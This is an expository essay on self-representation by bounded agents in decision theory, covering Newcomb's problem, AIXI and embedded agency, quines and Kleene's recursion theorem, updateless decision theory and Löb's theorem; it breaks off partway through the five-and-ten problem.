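# How bounded agents represent themselves in decision theory: self-description and basic symbols for one's own actions

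## What a bounded agent has to represent about itself

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. In the textbook version, the agent has a set of possible actions, a probability for each outcome of each action, and a number (the utility) for how good each outcome would be. None of these describes the agent itself. Often the agent doesn't need such a description. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, needs beliefs about rain and hardly any about herself. But when an outcome depends on what the agent will do tomorrow, or on what somebody else has worked out about how the agent decides, some of the facts the agent is uncertain about are facts about itself, and it needs a way to represent them.

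A *bounded agent*, such as a person, an animal or a computer program, has finite memory and can carry out only a finite number of computing steps before it must act. Its representation of itself therefore has to fit in that memory, along with everything else it knows. There are two main ways to do this. One gives the agent a description of its own program. The other adds a few basic symbols for the agent's own actions to its language, without describing the program.

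### A formal model

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent has a memory state $m_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$. It then acts and updates its memory:

$$a_t = \pi(m_t, o_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = f(m_t, o_t, a_t).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every combination of memory and observation, and $f$ is the rule that determines what the agent will remember. Together they make up the agent's *dynamics*, and a written description of the dynamics is the agent's *source code*. The source code stays the same from step to step while the memory state changes.

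This is close to the definition in Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), where a fixed machine runs a program for one time step on the current internal state and observation, and returns a new state and an action. Only finitely many instructions fit into a step, and if the program is still calculating when the step ends, the machine may take no action. A given machine can therefore produce far fewer behaviours on time than programs could eventually compute. In chess under tournament rules, for example, a player who always makes the move with the best expected result exists as a mathematical function, but no personal computer implements it, because searching to the end of the game would take far longer than the clock allows. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program that the machine can run, rather than the best action. With eight megabytes of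 memory there are $2^{2^{26}}$ programs to choose from, and at least one of them plays chess as well as that machine can.

*Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (Wilson, 2025) instead lets the action depend on memory alone, because in its model the observation arrives after the action. It defines two agents as equivalent if they give the same results in every environment. It follows that equivalent agents can differ only in how they would update their memory after actions they never take. Strictly, $f$ does not need $a_t$, because memory and observation already fix the action. But $a_t$ is useful for deliberation, since an agent considering an action it will reject still has to ask what it would remember after taking it, and its actual behaviour does not reveal the answer.

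An agent does not have to store everything it "remembers" in $m_t$. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study bounded agents that can read traces of the past from their surroundings, as a reader does with a folded page corner. They prove that when one observation guarantees that another came earlier, an entry can be removed from the agent's history without losing information about what comes next. In their experiments, simple learning programs searched for a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. A learner with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible shortest path collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. The learners did not need to represent themselves to benefit from the path.

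### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

The *expected utility* of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability times utility, and the standard advice is to take the action for which this sum is largest. The dispute is over which probabilities to use. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set out the two main answers with the help of a hidden state $s$, something that the agent cannot see and that may influence both its action $a$ and the outcome $e$. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) and *causal decision theory* (CDT) then maximize

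$$\text{EDT:}\ \sum_e u(e) \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s \mid a), \qquad \text{CDT:}\ \sum_e u(e) \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s).$$

The formulas differ in one term. An evidential agent uses $P(s \mid a)$ because it treats its own action as evidence about the hidden state. A causal agent uses $P(s)$ because it treats the action as an intervention, which gives no evidence about what came before.

Evidential and causal agents choose differently in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100. For an evidential agent, taking one box is worth \$990,000 and taking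 both is worth \$11,000. For a causal agent, the choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes yields \$1,000 more, whatever probability the agent gives to the million being there. The evidential agent prefers one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent, which is why Everitt and colleagues expect problems with this structure to be common, for instance when an employer guesses whether an applicant is trustworthy. Philosophers have not settled which choice is right. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4 per cent favoured two boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured one.

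The same paper includes a case where EDT seems to go wrong. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Petting a kitten is pleasant and does not cause infection, but it is evidence of infection, so an agent following EDT would leave the kitten alone.

The hidden state is a forecast of the agent's choice in one story and a cause of that choice in the other. An agent for whom $P(s \mid a)$ differs from $P(s)$ has a belief about how its own actions correlate with that state. That belief is a small self-model, even if no one meant to give the agent one.

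### Outside the world or inside it

The best-known formal model of an ideally intelligent agent leaves the self out. Marcus Hutter's AIXI picks its action at step $k$, for a lifetime of $m$ steps, by the rule

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The rightmost sum in the formula covers every program $q$ that would produce the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ on a universal computer $U$, given the agent's actions as input from outside. Longer programs count for less. The rest of the formula adds up the rewards and picks the action that leads to the highest total. Every program in the sum is computable and AIXI is not, so no hypothesis that AIXI considers can contain AIXI.

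*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her world, is made of the same sort of parts as the rest of it, and can reason about and change herself. Alexei can consider what the game would do for each button he might press. Emmy's action is itself a fact about the world she is reasoning about, and it is much less clear what it means for her to compare alternatives.

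The most direct repair to AIXI is to have it predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study this repair in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They prove that in a very simple environment, which returns each action to the agent as its next percept, there are sequences of actions for which the modified agent never properly learns the pattern. Ordinary AIXI does not have this problem there. But the bad sequences are uncomputable and adversarial, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent's own policy would ever generate one, so the result does not prove that the repair fails in practice. They also show that a standard rescaling of the probabilities lets the agent learn any deterministic environment.

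Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and replace the environment with a "universe" that contains the agent, so that what the agent learns about itself can change its beliefs about its surroundings, and vice versa. The universal version of their agent starts with a prior (its initial probabilities) over all computable universes. It is an ideal to measure against, which no agent with finite memory could achieve.

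### Why a full copy does not fit

A memory of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible states. If an agent sets aside $k$ of its bits for a copy of the whole memory, it has $n-k$ left for everything else. The $k$ bits can take $2^k$ values, and a faithful copy has to differ for each of the $2^n$ states, so $k$ must equal $n$, leaving no bits for anything else. For example, a three-bit memory has eight states, but a two-bit copy can distinguish only four of them. As Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A faster processor would not help, because the limit depends only on the number of bits.

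Others have published related arguments. Breuer, in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995, online 2022), argues that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether classical or quantum, deterministic or random. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, model an agent as a finite automaton running inside a larger computation, such as a patch of cells in Conway's Game of Life. The size of the agent's internal state space limits its capacity, and there are always patterns of behaviour that it cannot produce.

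The counting argument applies to a literal copy of the agent's memory state, not to its source code. A program can be far shorter than the memory it works with, and it does not grow as the memory fills up, so the agent may have plenty of room for a complete description of its dynamics. It may still lack the time to work out what that description implies. *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of the embedded agency essay that Demski and Garrabrant wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a similar agent, which knows the true physics and starting conditions of its universe but can infer their consequences only very roughly. Uncertainty about the result of a computation one has not carried out is called *logical uncertainty*. An agent can have it about its own next action even when it has its full source code.

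An agent can still compress its self-model. If one half of its memory always duplicates the other, either half determines the whole. This works only if the memory has some redundancy, since no scheme can shorten all $2^n$ states. The self-model can also be partial. An agent that has to know whether it will keep a promise on Friday does not need to represent the rest of Friday's memory.

### Three days, two actions

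A small example, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how partial the self-model can be. On each of three days, an agent sees a signal, 0 or 1, and then picks 0 or 1. It earns 4 points for matching the signal and loses 3 points if its action differs from the previous day's, a penalty that doesn't apply on day 1. Today is day 1 and the signal is 0. Each of the two later signals will be 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the other. The agent knows all this. It must choose between picking 0 to earn 4 points now and picking 1 so that it can probably match the later signals without a penalty.

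Which action is better today depends on what the agent will do on days 2 and 3. Suppose first that its later selves repeat the action they find stored in memory. Picking 1 then earns nothing today and an expected 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 on each later day, or 7.2 in all. Picking 0 earns 4 today and an expected 0.4 on each later day, or 4.8 in all.

Now suppose that the later selves always follow the signal. They earn 4 on each of the two later days, whatever the agent picks today. The signal changes between days 2 and 3 with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the expected loss from switching is 0.18 × 3 = 0.54. Between days 1 and 2, the expected loss is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 if the agent picks 0 today and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 if it picks 1. The expected total is therefore 4 + 4 + 4 − 2.7 − 0.54 = 8.76 for picking 0 and 4 + 4 − 0.3 − 0.54 = 7.16 for picking 1.

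If the later selves choose optimally, we work backwards from day 3. The agent should always follow the signal that day, since even after the penalty a match leaves 1 and a mismatch leaves 0. Day 3 is therefore worth an expected 3.7 to an agent that picked 1 on day 2, and 1.3 to one that picked 0. On day 2, an agent that started with 0 should also follow the signal, which gives 8.76 as before. An agent that started with 1 should follow a signal of 1, for 4 + 3.7 = 7.7. It should ignore a signal of 0, because staying with 1 is worth 3.7 and switching is worth only 1 + 1.3 = 2.3. Picking 1 today is then worth 0.9 × 7.7 + 0.1 × 3.7 = 7.3.

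| What the later selves do | Value of picking 0 today | Value of picking 1 today | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the stored action | 4.8 | 7.2 | 1 |
| Always follow the signal | 8.76 | 7.16 | 0 |
| Choose optimally | 8.76 | 7.3 | 0 |

The signals, payoffs and probabilities are the same in every row, so the right act changes only because the self-model does. AIXI's formula assumes the self-model in the last row, since its chain of maxima values today's action as if every later action will be optimal too. If an agent's later selves in fact repeat, this assumption leads it to pick 0 and expect 8.76, but it gets 4.8 when it could have had 7.2. Everitt and colleagues describe a related fault, *time inconsistency*, in which an agent plans on a later action and then takes a different one. They attribute this to bad planning, because the agent has wrongly anticipated its own actions.

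If the agent is unsure whether its later selves will repeat or follow, it can avoid the mistake by representing one number, the probability that they will repeat. Picking 1 gains 2.4 if they repeat and loses 1.6 if they follow, so it is the better act whenever that probability is above 0.4. The probability is a belief about the agent's own dynamics, and it takes far less space to store than a copy of the agent's memory.

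If the agent is a little less certain, the example also separates causal and evidential decision theory. Suppose the agent runs on the same dynamics all three days and thinks it equally likely that it is a follower or a repeater, where a repeater tosses a coin for its first action. The hidden state is now the agent's own program. A causal agent keeps the odds even whichever act it considers. It values picking 1 at 7.18 and picking 0 at 6.78, so it picks 1. An evidential agent reasons that a follower would never pick 1 on a signal of 0, so picking 1 would prove that it is a repeater, which makes that act worth 7.2. Picking 0 would raise the probability that it is a follower to two thirds, which makes that act worth 7.44, so it picks 0.

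### Two ways to supply the self-model

In the first approach, the agent works from its source code. Its program can produce a complete copy of its own text, which is called *quining*, and the agent reasons about that text as it would about any other program. It refers to itself by description, as whatever runs this code. Demski and Garrabrant use quining to write an agent and its universe as two short programs that can refer to each other. In the three-day example, such an agent would work out what its code does on days 2 and 3 for each action it might store today, then add up the payoffs.

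In the second approach, the agent's language has *primitive symbols* for its previous, present and next actions: $A_{past}$, $A_{now}$ and $A_{next}$. They get their reference from their role in the agent's reasoning rather than from a description. The agent connects them to its observations through *bridging axioms*, which are assumptions that link a symbol to something in memory or in the world. MIRI sketches a similar division between self-knowledge available through introspection and hypotheses about the universe, with a "bridging hypothesis" connecting the two. On day 1 of the example, the agent might hold as axioms that tomorrow's memory will contain a record of $A_{now}$, and that $A_{next}$ will equal that record with probability 0.3 and will otherwise match tomorrow's signal. It could then compare 0 and 1 as values of $A_{now}$ without describing the program that makes the choice.

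## How a program can contain a description of itself

An agent that reasons from its source code first needs access to that code. A program on an ordinary computer could open its own file, but an agent may have no such file, and it doesn't need one. A *quine*, which Douglas Hofstadter named after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, is a program that takes no input and prints its own complete text.

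At first sight no such program could exist. To print a text, a program normally has to contain that text together with a command to print it, which makes the program longer than its output. Adding the command to the text doesn't help, because the program then needs another command to print the longer text, and so on without end. The way out is to use a single text twice, which also works in English:

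> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction produces a copy of it. The words in quotation marks are the data, and the same words without quotation marks are the instruction. The quotation doesn't contain a smaller quotation, so the copies don't continue endlessly.

### A quine in three lines

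Here is the same idea in the programming language Python:

```python
data = 'print("data =", repr(data))\nprint(data)'
print("data =", repr(data))
print(data)
```

Line 1 stores a text under the name `data`. The text is exactly lines 2 and 3, with `\n` standing for the line break between them. Line 2 prints `data =` and then `repr(data)`, which is the stored text as it would be typed in code, with quotation marks and the line break written as `\n`. This reproduces line 1. Line 3 prints the stored text itself, which reproduces lines 2 and 3, so the output is the whole program.

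The program stores only two of its three lines and constructs the remaining one by adding quotation marks. Moss (2023), in *Algebra of Self-Expression*, classifies the quines in two small formal systems and thinks the result explains why quines in any language are "pretty much the same, except for inessential details". His classification doesn't cover quines that substitute one text into another, as the Python quines he found online do. A program can print itself even in a very limited language. In the online lesson *Self-Replicating Programs*, every instruction consists of the symbols 1 and #, and the self-printing program takes 14,204 steps to write itself out.

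An agent has little use for printing its own text, but it can do other things with it. The next program assembles its text under the name `me` and then counts the characters:

```python
data = 'me = "data = " + repr(data) + "\\n" + data\nprint(len(me))'
me = "data = " + repr(data) + "\n" + data
print(len(me))
```

The program prints 124, its own length. A programmer can make it do something else with its text by replacing both the last line and the copy of that line inside `data`.

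### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the last line can be any computation at all. Give every program a number, and write $\varphi_e(x)$ for the result of running program $e$ on input $x$. Kleene's *second recursion theorem* states that for every computable function $f$ of two inputs there is a program $z$ such that, for every $x$,

$$\varphi_z(x) = f(z, x).$$

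Here $f$ is whatever we want a program to do with its own source code and an input, and the theorem guarantees that a program that does this exists. If computing $f(z,x)$ never ends, then running $z$ on $x$ never ends either.

The proof is short enough that, as Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, points out, Kleene gave it in two lines. Let $S(t,y)$ be the program we get by building $y$ into program $t$ as its first input, so that $\varphi_{S(t,y)}(x) = \varphi_t(y,x)$. Computing $S$ is only a matter of editing text. Now let $e$ be a program that takes inputs $t$ and $x$ and computes $f(S(t,t),x)$, and let $z = S(e,e)$. Then

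$$\varphi_z(x) = \varphi_{S(e,e)}(x) = \varphi_e(e,x) = f(S(e,e),x) = f(z,x).$$

In the Python examples, $e$ corresponds to lines 2 and 3, which can't run until something supplies a text called `data`. The function $S$ adds line 1, which supplies it, and $z$ is the complete program. When Kleene's students asked him how he found the proof, he said he had just "fiddled around" with the assumption about $S$.

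One simple application is a program that answers yes if its input is its own source code and no otherwise. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) lists this program and also uses the theorem to let procedures call themselves on Turing machines, which have no built-in support for recursion. Self-description can also make a program very compact. In *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, Case takes any computable function $H$, however fast it grows, and considers a program that measures its own length in bits, $n$, and accepts exactly the numbers from 0 to $H(n)$. The program accepts only finitely many numbers, but a list of them could be far too long to fit inside it. Case also states that, in any natural programming system, the self-describing program takes time at most proportional to the sum of the length and running time of the program that computes $f$, so obtaining the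 copy adds little time.

Hartley Rogers later published a version about transformations of programs. For every computable way $h$ of turning one program into another, some program $e$ behaves exactly like the transformed program $h(e)$. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this version to derive the quine and John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, a machine that builds a copy of itself from a description. Fenner's *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (2024) derives Rogers's and Kleene's theorems from each other. According to *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017), Samuel Moelius compared the two forms in detail and found Kleene's more natural and general. Kleene's form is also more convenient for an agent, because it gives the agent its own source code as an input to reason about.

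Fenner also proves a version, which he credits to Raymond Smullyan, in which each of two programs can use the source code of both. Demski and Garrabrant need this kind of mutual reference for their agent and universe. Case notes that the theorem fails in some rather unnatural programming systems, even though they can compute everything computable.

### The same construction in logic

Kurt Gödel had used this construction for sentences in 1931. A formal theory of arithmetic has statements about numbers, and Gödel gave each formula a number, so that some of these statements are also about formulas. Write $\ulcorner G \urcorner$ for the number of the sentence $G$. The *diagonal lemma* states that for every formula $\psi(x)$ with one gap, $x$, there is a sentence $G$ for which the theory proves

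$$G \leftrightarrow \psi(\ulcorner G \urcorner).$$

To find $G$, let $\mathrm{sub}(n)$ be the number of the sentence we get by putting $n$ in the gap of formula number $n$. Let $m$ be the number of the formula $\psi(\mathrm{sub}(x))$. Putting $m$ in the gap of this formula gives the sentence $\psi(\mathrm{sub}(m))$, which is $G$. By the definition of $\mathrm{sub}$, $\mathrm{sub}(m)$ is the number of $G$, so $G$ is true if and only if $\psi$ holds of $G$'s number.

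| | Program | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Text with a gap | $e$ | $\psi(\mathrm{sub}(x))$, number $m$ |
| The text's own number fills the gap | $S(e,e)$ | $\psi(\mathrm{sub}(m))$ |
| Result | $\varphi_z(x) = f(z,x)$ | $G \leftrightarrow \psi(\ulcorner G \urcorner)$ |

*A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* treats the constructions of self-referential sentences and self-referential machines as cases of one general scheme. According to Case, they differ in that the sentence asserts something about itself, while the machine computes something about itself.

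Gödel chose "is not provable" for $\psi$, which led to his incompleteness theorem. Fenner reaches the theorem through a program $R$ that searches all proofs in some theory for a proof that $R$ never halts, and halts if it finds one. If the theory had such a proof, $R$ would find it and halt, so the theory would have proved something false. Therefore, if the theory proves only truths, $R$ runs forever and the theory cannot prove that it does. An agent that learns about its own code by proving theorems may likewise miss true facts about that code, even with unlimited time.

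### The three-day agent with its own source code

The agent in the three-day example earned 4 points for matching each day's signal and lost 3 for changing its action from one day to the next. The following sketch of a program for it uses `policy` for $\pi$ and `update` for $f$. The memory holds the day number and the previous action.

```
source = own text, assembled as in the quine

policy(memory, signal):
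    for each act in {0, 1}:
        value[act] = payoff(memory, signal, act)
                     + future(update(memory, signal, act))
    return the act with the higher value

update(memory, signal, act):
    return (day + 1, act)

future(memory):
    if day > 3: return 0
    total = 0
    for each signal s, with probability p:
        act = run policy from source on (memory, s)
        total = total + p × (payoff(memory, s, act)
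                             + future(update(memory, s, act)))
    return total
```

The line that begins `act =` computes what the agent will do on a later day by running the agent's own code on the memory it would have then. If the agent picks 0 today, it will follow the signal on day 2, but if it picks 1 today, it will pick 1 on day 2 whatever the signal. Adding up the payoffs gives 8.76 for picking 0 and 7.3 for picking 1, as before, so the agent picks 0.

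If we add a line at the top of `policy` that makes the agent return its previous action on every day after the first, the agent can predict the change by running its own source code, which includes the new line. It finds that its later selves will repeat its first action, so the values become 4.8 and 7.2, and it picks 1. AIXI's formula would still assume optimal later choices.

In most programming languages, `future` could call `policy` directly, without the agent reading its own text. The agent needs the text to do something other than run it, such as prove a theorem about it or check whether another program is the same. Either way, the calculation takes time. The sketch runs `policy` 29 times for three days and would need about eight million runs for ten, although its text would be almost unchanged. An agent that saved its answers would need at most 37 runs for ten days, because each day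 after the first has only four combinations of previous action and signal.

### Source code, memory and machine

An agent's source code leaves out the agent's present memory, such as the pair (2, 1) on day 2 after picking 1. It also leaves out the physical machine, including its voltages and its place in the world.

These differences were central to an exchange about Rob Bensinger's LessWrong post *Building Phenomenological Bridges*. Bensinger describes an imaginary agent called Cai, which believes it is the black middle tile of a three-by-three grid. Cai's reasoning is far too complicated to fit in one tile, so its model of itself must leave things out. A footnote adds that no agent could represent itself completely, because it would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on without end. A commenter called this "obviously false", since an agent can have an exact description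 of itself by quining. Another replied that a quine prints only the source code, not the contents of main memory or the processor's registers (the small stores it calculates with). For example, to find out why a particular neural network fails at a task, one has to look at both the code for the learning rule and the connections the network has learned, which are in memory.

The critic is right that the footnote's regress argument fails for source code, because the three-line quine produces a complete description of its code without any copies inside copies. But the reply is right that the code alone doesn't determine what the agent will do. On day 2, with a signal of 0, the three-day agent picks 0 if its memory is (2, 0) and 1 if its memory is (2, 1), although its code is the same in both cases. The counting argument about $n$ bits and $2^n$ states is also a better reason than the regress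 to think that a complete self-representation won't fit, because it applies to the memory and not to the code.

The critic also argued that every self-representation has to stop at some level of detail, since otherwise even a model of one's quarks would be incomplete. This seems to justify leaving out voltages, which an agent can usually ignore as long as the machine works, but it doesn't justify leaving out memory, which changes the agent's actions.

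Other commenters suggested ways for an agent to find out about its memory. It can look up any part when it needs to, as a Python object can read its own variables. It can also study a snapshot of its memory, though the snapshot will show a past state. An agent that receives no input could recover any earlier state by running its code from the start. An agent that does receive input would also need a record of all its input, which a bounded agent may not have room to store. One reply was that the limit described in the footnote applies only to what an agent can represent at one time, not to what it can find out about itself over time.

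An agent could also build a complete replica outside itself. A separate comment in the thread described such a replica as "more like a cheat sheet than like a belief or perception". Case, who uses the regress to argue that a machine cannot contain a complete model of itself, proposes something similar. He imagines a robot with a transparent front that stands before a mirror and copies its own mechanism onto a board, which his web page *Machine Self-Reference* describes as expandable. A bounded agent has no expandable board, and if it must rely on the board while it thinks, the board is in effect part of its memory. The copy shows the robot's fixed mechanism, so it corresponds to source code rather than a running record of the robot's state.

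A program also can't tell from its own code which computer it is running on, because two computers can run the same program. To find out, an agent needs observations and bridging axioms.

### Why an agent cannot always predict itself

Suppose that $P$ is a program for predicting other programs. It takes a program's source code and an input, and returns the action, 0 or 1, that it expects. By Kleene's theorem there is an agent $D$ that runs $P$ on its own source code and its present input $x$, and then does the opposite:

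$$D(x) = 1 - P(D,x).$$

Since $D(x) = 1 - P(D,x)$, a correct prediction would mean that $D(x) = 1 - D(x)$. Then $D(x)$ would be one half, but $D$ can only choose 0 or 1. So any answer $P$ gives about $D$ is wrong, and if $P$ gives no answer, $D$ waits forever. A better predictor doesn't help, because there is a different $D$ for every $P$. Fenner uses this argument to show that no program can decide, for every machine and input, whether the machine will accept the input. Case describes it as a game in which one player proposes a program meant to predict whether machines halt, and the other responds with a machine that runs the program to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite.

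A bounded agent has a deadline, so its action is always computable. Suppose $D$ has 1,000 steps. It runs $P$ for the first 990 and uses the last 10 to do the opposite of what $P$ outputs. Someone else can predict $D$ perfectly by simulating all 1,000 steps. But $D$ can't get that prediction in time to use it, because the simulation would have to include the steps $D$ takes after seeing the result.

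Most agents have no reason to defy predictions about themselves, but they can still get stuck trying to make those predictions. Suppose an agent's deliberation includes a full step-by-step simulation of what it will do with its present memory and observation. If the deliberation took $T$ steps, the simulation would take at least $T$, and the agent would need at least one more to use the result. So $T \geq T + 1$, which is impossible for any finite $T$. The simulated agent starts a simulation of its own, the agent inside that one does the same, and none of them finishes. One of Fenner's student exercises describes a machine whose only instruction is to run itself on its own input, which loops for the same reason. On a bounded machine, time runs out before the simulation finishes, and the agent may take no action.

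The three-day agent avoids this regress because it predicts only its actions on later days. To predict day 2 it must predict day 3, and on day 3 there are no later days to predict. If it tried to predict what it was about to do today, with the same memory and signal, it would first have to make that same prediction. Stopping the simulation after, say, 100 steps would end the regress, but the agent would then learn what an interrupted copy of itself does, which may differ from what it does itself.

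An agent can sometimes predict its own output without simulating itself. If the first line of its program returns 0, it can see from the text that it will return 0. More generally, it may be able to prove what its program does, with a proof that takes fewer steps than running the program. Some decision rules rely on such proofs.

How much an agent can know about its own code also depends on what else it knows. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, starts from a well-known result that an idealised machine capable of logic, arithmetic and reflection cannot know which program generates its own knowledge. The proofs assume that the machine knows that everything it knows is true. Alexander drops this assumption and constructs a machine that knows its own code but doesn't know that its knowledge is always true. Kleene's theorem gives any program access to its own text, but it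 doesn't guarantee that the agent knows this text generates everything it knows.

An agent can also know general facts about its behaviour without predicting each action. Case's example for people is "I'm grumpy, upon arising, 85% of the time." He considers an agent's complete source code more basic, because a sufficiently powerful theory could prove facts of this kind from it. But the proof might take far more time than a bounded agent has. People who know they are grumpy in the morning have usually learned it from past mornings, without seeing a description of their own brain.

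## Decision rules that find the agent by its source code

The three-day agent used its source code to predict its later actions, but an agent can also use it to find out where in the world its decision makes a difference. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor may have run a copy of the agent's program before filling the boxes. An agent that recognises the copy can work out that the copy's answer will match its own. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT) builds on this idea and goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. The post did not yet use the name, as the *Timeline of decision theory* notes.

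### Choosing what a program returns

Dai imagines an AI with source code $S$ that is given a string $X$ containing all its memories and sensory data and has to return an output $Y$. To choose, the AI asks what would be different if $S$, given $X$, returned $Y$ rather than some other output $Z$. Any program that calls $S$ with the input $X$ would then receive $Y$. If a second program always gives the same output as $S$, anything that depends on that program would change too, even if nobody copied the program from $S$. Running $S$ would not help the AI choose, because the question is what $S$ should be.

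Dai treats the physical universe as a program that calls $S$ wherever the agent is. An agent that doesn't know which program its universe is has a list of candidates, and a utility function $u$ over the ways $E$ in which they could run. For each output $Y$, a part of the agent that Dai calls its "mathematical intuition" assigns probabilities $P_Y(E)$, and the agent returns

$$Y^* = \arg\max_Y \sum_E P_Y(E)\,u(E).$$

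Dai left open how mathematical intuition would work (the problem of logical uncertainty) and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

The theory is "updateless" because the agent doesn't discard possibilities that its observations seem to rule out. This matters in *counterfactual mugging*, a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009. In Dai's version, the agent has \$100 and a predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks for the \$100. On tails, Omega pays the agent \$10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it has nothing to gain from paying. A UDT agent compares its program's two possible outputs across both sides of the coin. Paying leaves it with \$0 on heads and \$10,100 on tails, an average of \$5,050. Refusing leaves it with \$100 either way, so it pays. Paying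 is still better as long as Omega is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

A UDT agent can still respond to evidence. Dai's other example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent sees the balls drawn so far, states a probability that the next one is red, and earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. The best program gives the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, such as 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn. An agent that updated its probabilities as usual would give the same answer.

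Dai's first version chose an output only for the input that the agent had received. That can fail when copies of a program have to coordinate. Suppose one copy receives the input 1, another receives the input 2, and both win a prize if one answers "left" and the other "right". Looking at input 1 alone, neither answer is better. But "left on 1, right on 2" is clearly a good policy, and if both copies break ties in the same way, they will settle on the same policy. Dai published a second version in 2010 that chooses a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes its value for a policy $f$ as

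$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,u(E),$$

where $M(f,E)$ is the probability of $E$ if the agent's program implements $f$. The agent finds the best policy $f^*$ and returns $f^*(X)$. If it remembers $f^*$, it never has to repeat the calculation. However, an agent with ten-bit inputs and two possible outputs has $2^{1024}$ policies to choose from, a number with 309 digits, so a bounded agent can't go through them one by one.

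### Searching for proofs

A more precise version of UDT replaces mathematical intuition with formal proofs. Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a deterministic agent in a deterministic world, both computer programs. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) points out that the world program has no parameters, so its output is already fixed. The agent can control that output only in the sense that different statements about the agent's action imply different statements about the output.

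Write $A()$ for what the agent's program returns and $U()$ for the utility that the world program returns. The agent knows the source code of both. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) has a short world program for Newcomb's problem, in which 1 means taking the opaque box and 2 means taking both:

```python
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
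```

The first call to `A()` is the prediction and the second is the choice. In its simplest form, the decision rule is to search, for each act $a$, for a proof of a statement of the form

$$A() = a \rightarrow U() = u,$$

and then take the act with the highest $u$. The proofs are in a formal system such as *Peano arithmetic* (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs.

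In Newcomb's problem, if $A()=1$, the opaque box contains \$1,000,000 and the program returns 1,000,000. If $A()=2$, the opaque box is empty and the program returns 1,000. An agent that proves both statements takes one box. A causal agent would hold the contents of the boxes fixed while varying its act, but here it can't vary one without the other, because both depend on $A()$.

Neither proof uses the agent's source code, since the world program already contains the name `A()` in both places. But the predictor might instead run a copy under a different name or with its instructions rearranged. Since nobody tells the agent where all its copies are, as one reply in the discussion of Slepnev's post points out, it would then have to compare the copy with its own code and prove that both return the same thing.

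### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows its own code may also prove things about what it will do. These proofs can lead it to take the worse of two acts, even in a world so simple that the right choice is obvious.

The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "PA proves $\varphi$". *Löb's theorem* states that

$$\text{if PA proves } \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then PA proves } \varphi.$$

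By Löb's theorem, PA can prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, meaning that $\varphi$ is true if it is provable, only for sentences $\varphi$ that it can prove anyway. The proof assumes that PA proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ and uses the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$. If PA proves $\psi$, it also proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$. A proof of $\psi$ can be checked in PA, so PA also proves $\Box\psi$, and therefore $\varphi$. This argument can be written out in PA, which gives $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$. Together with the assumption, this implies $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$, which is equivalent to $\psi$. So PA proves $\psi$, and hence $\Box\psi$ and $\varphi$.

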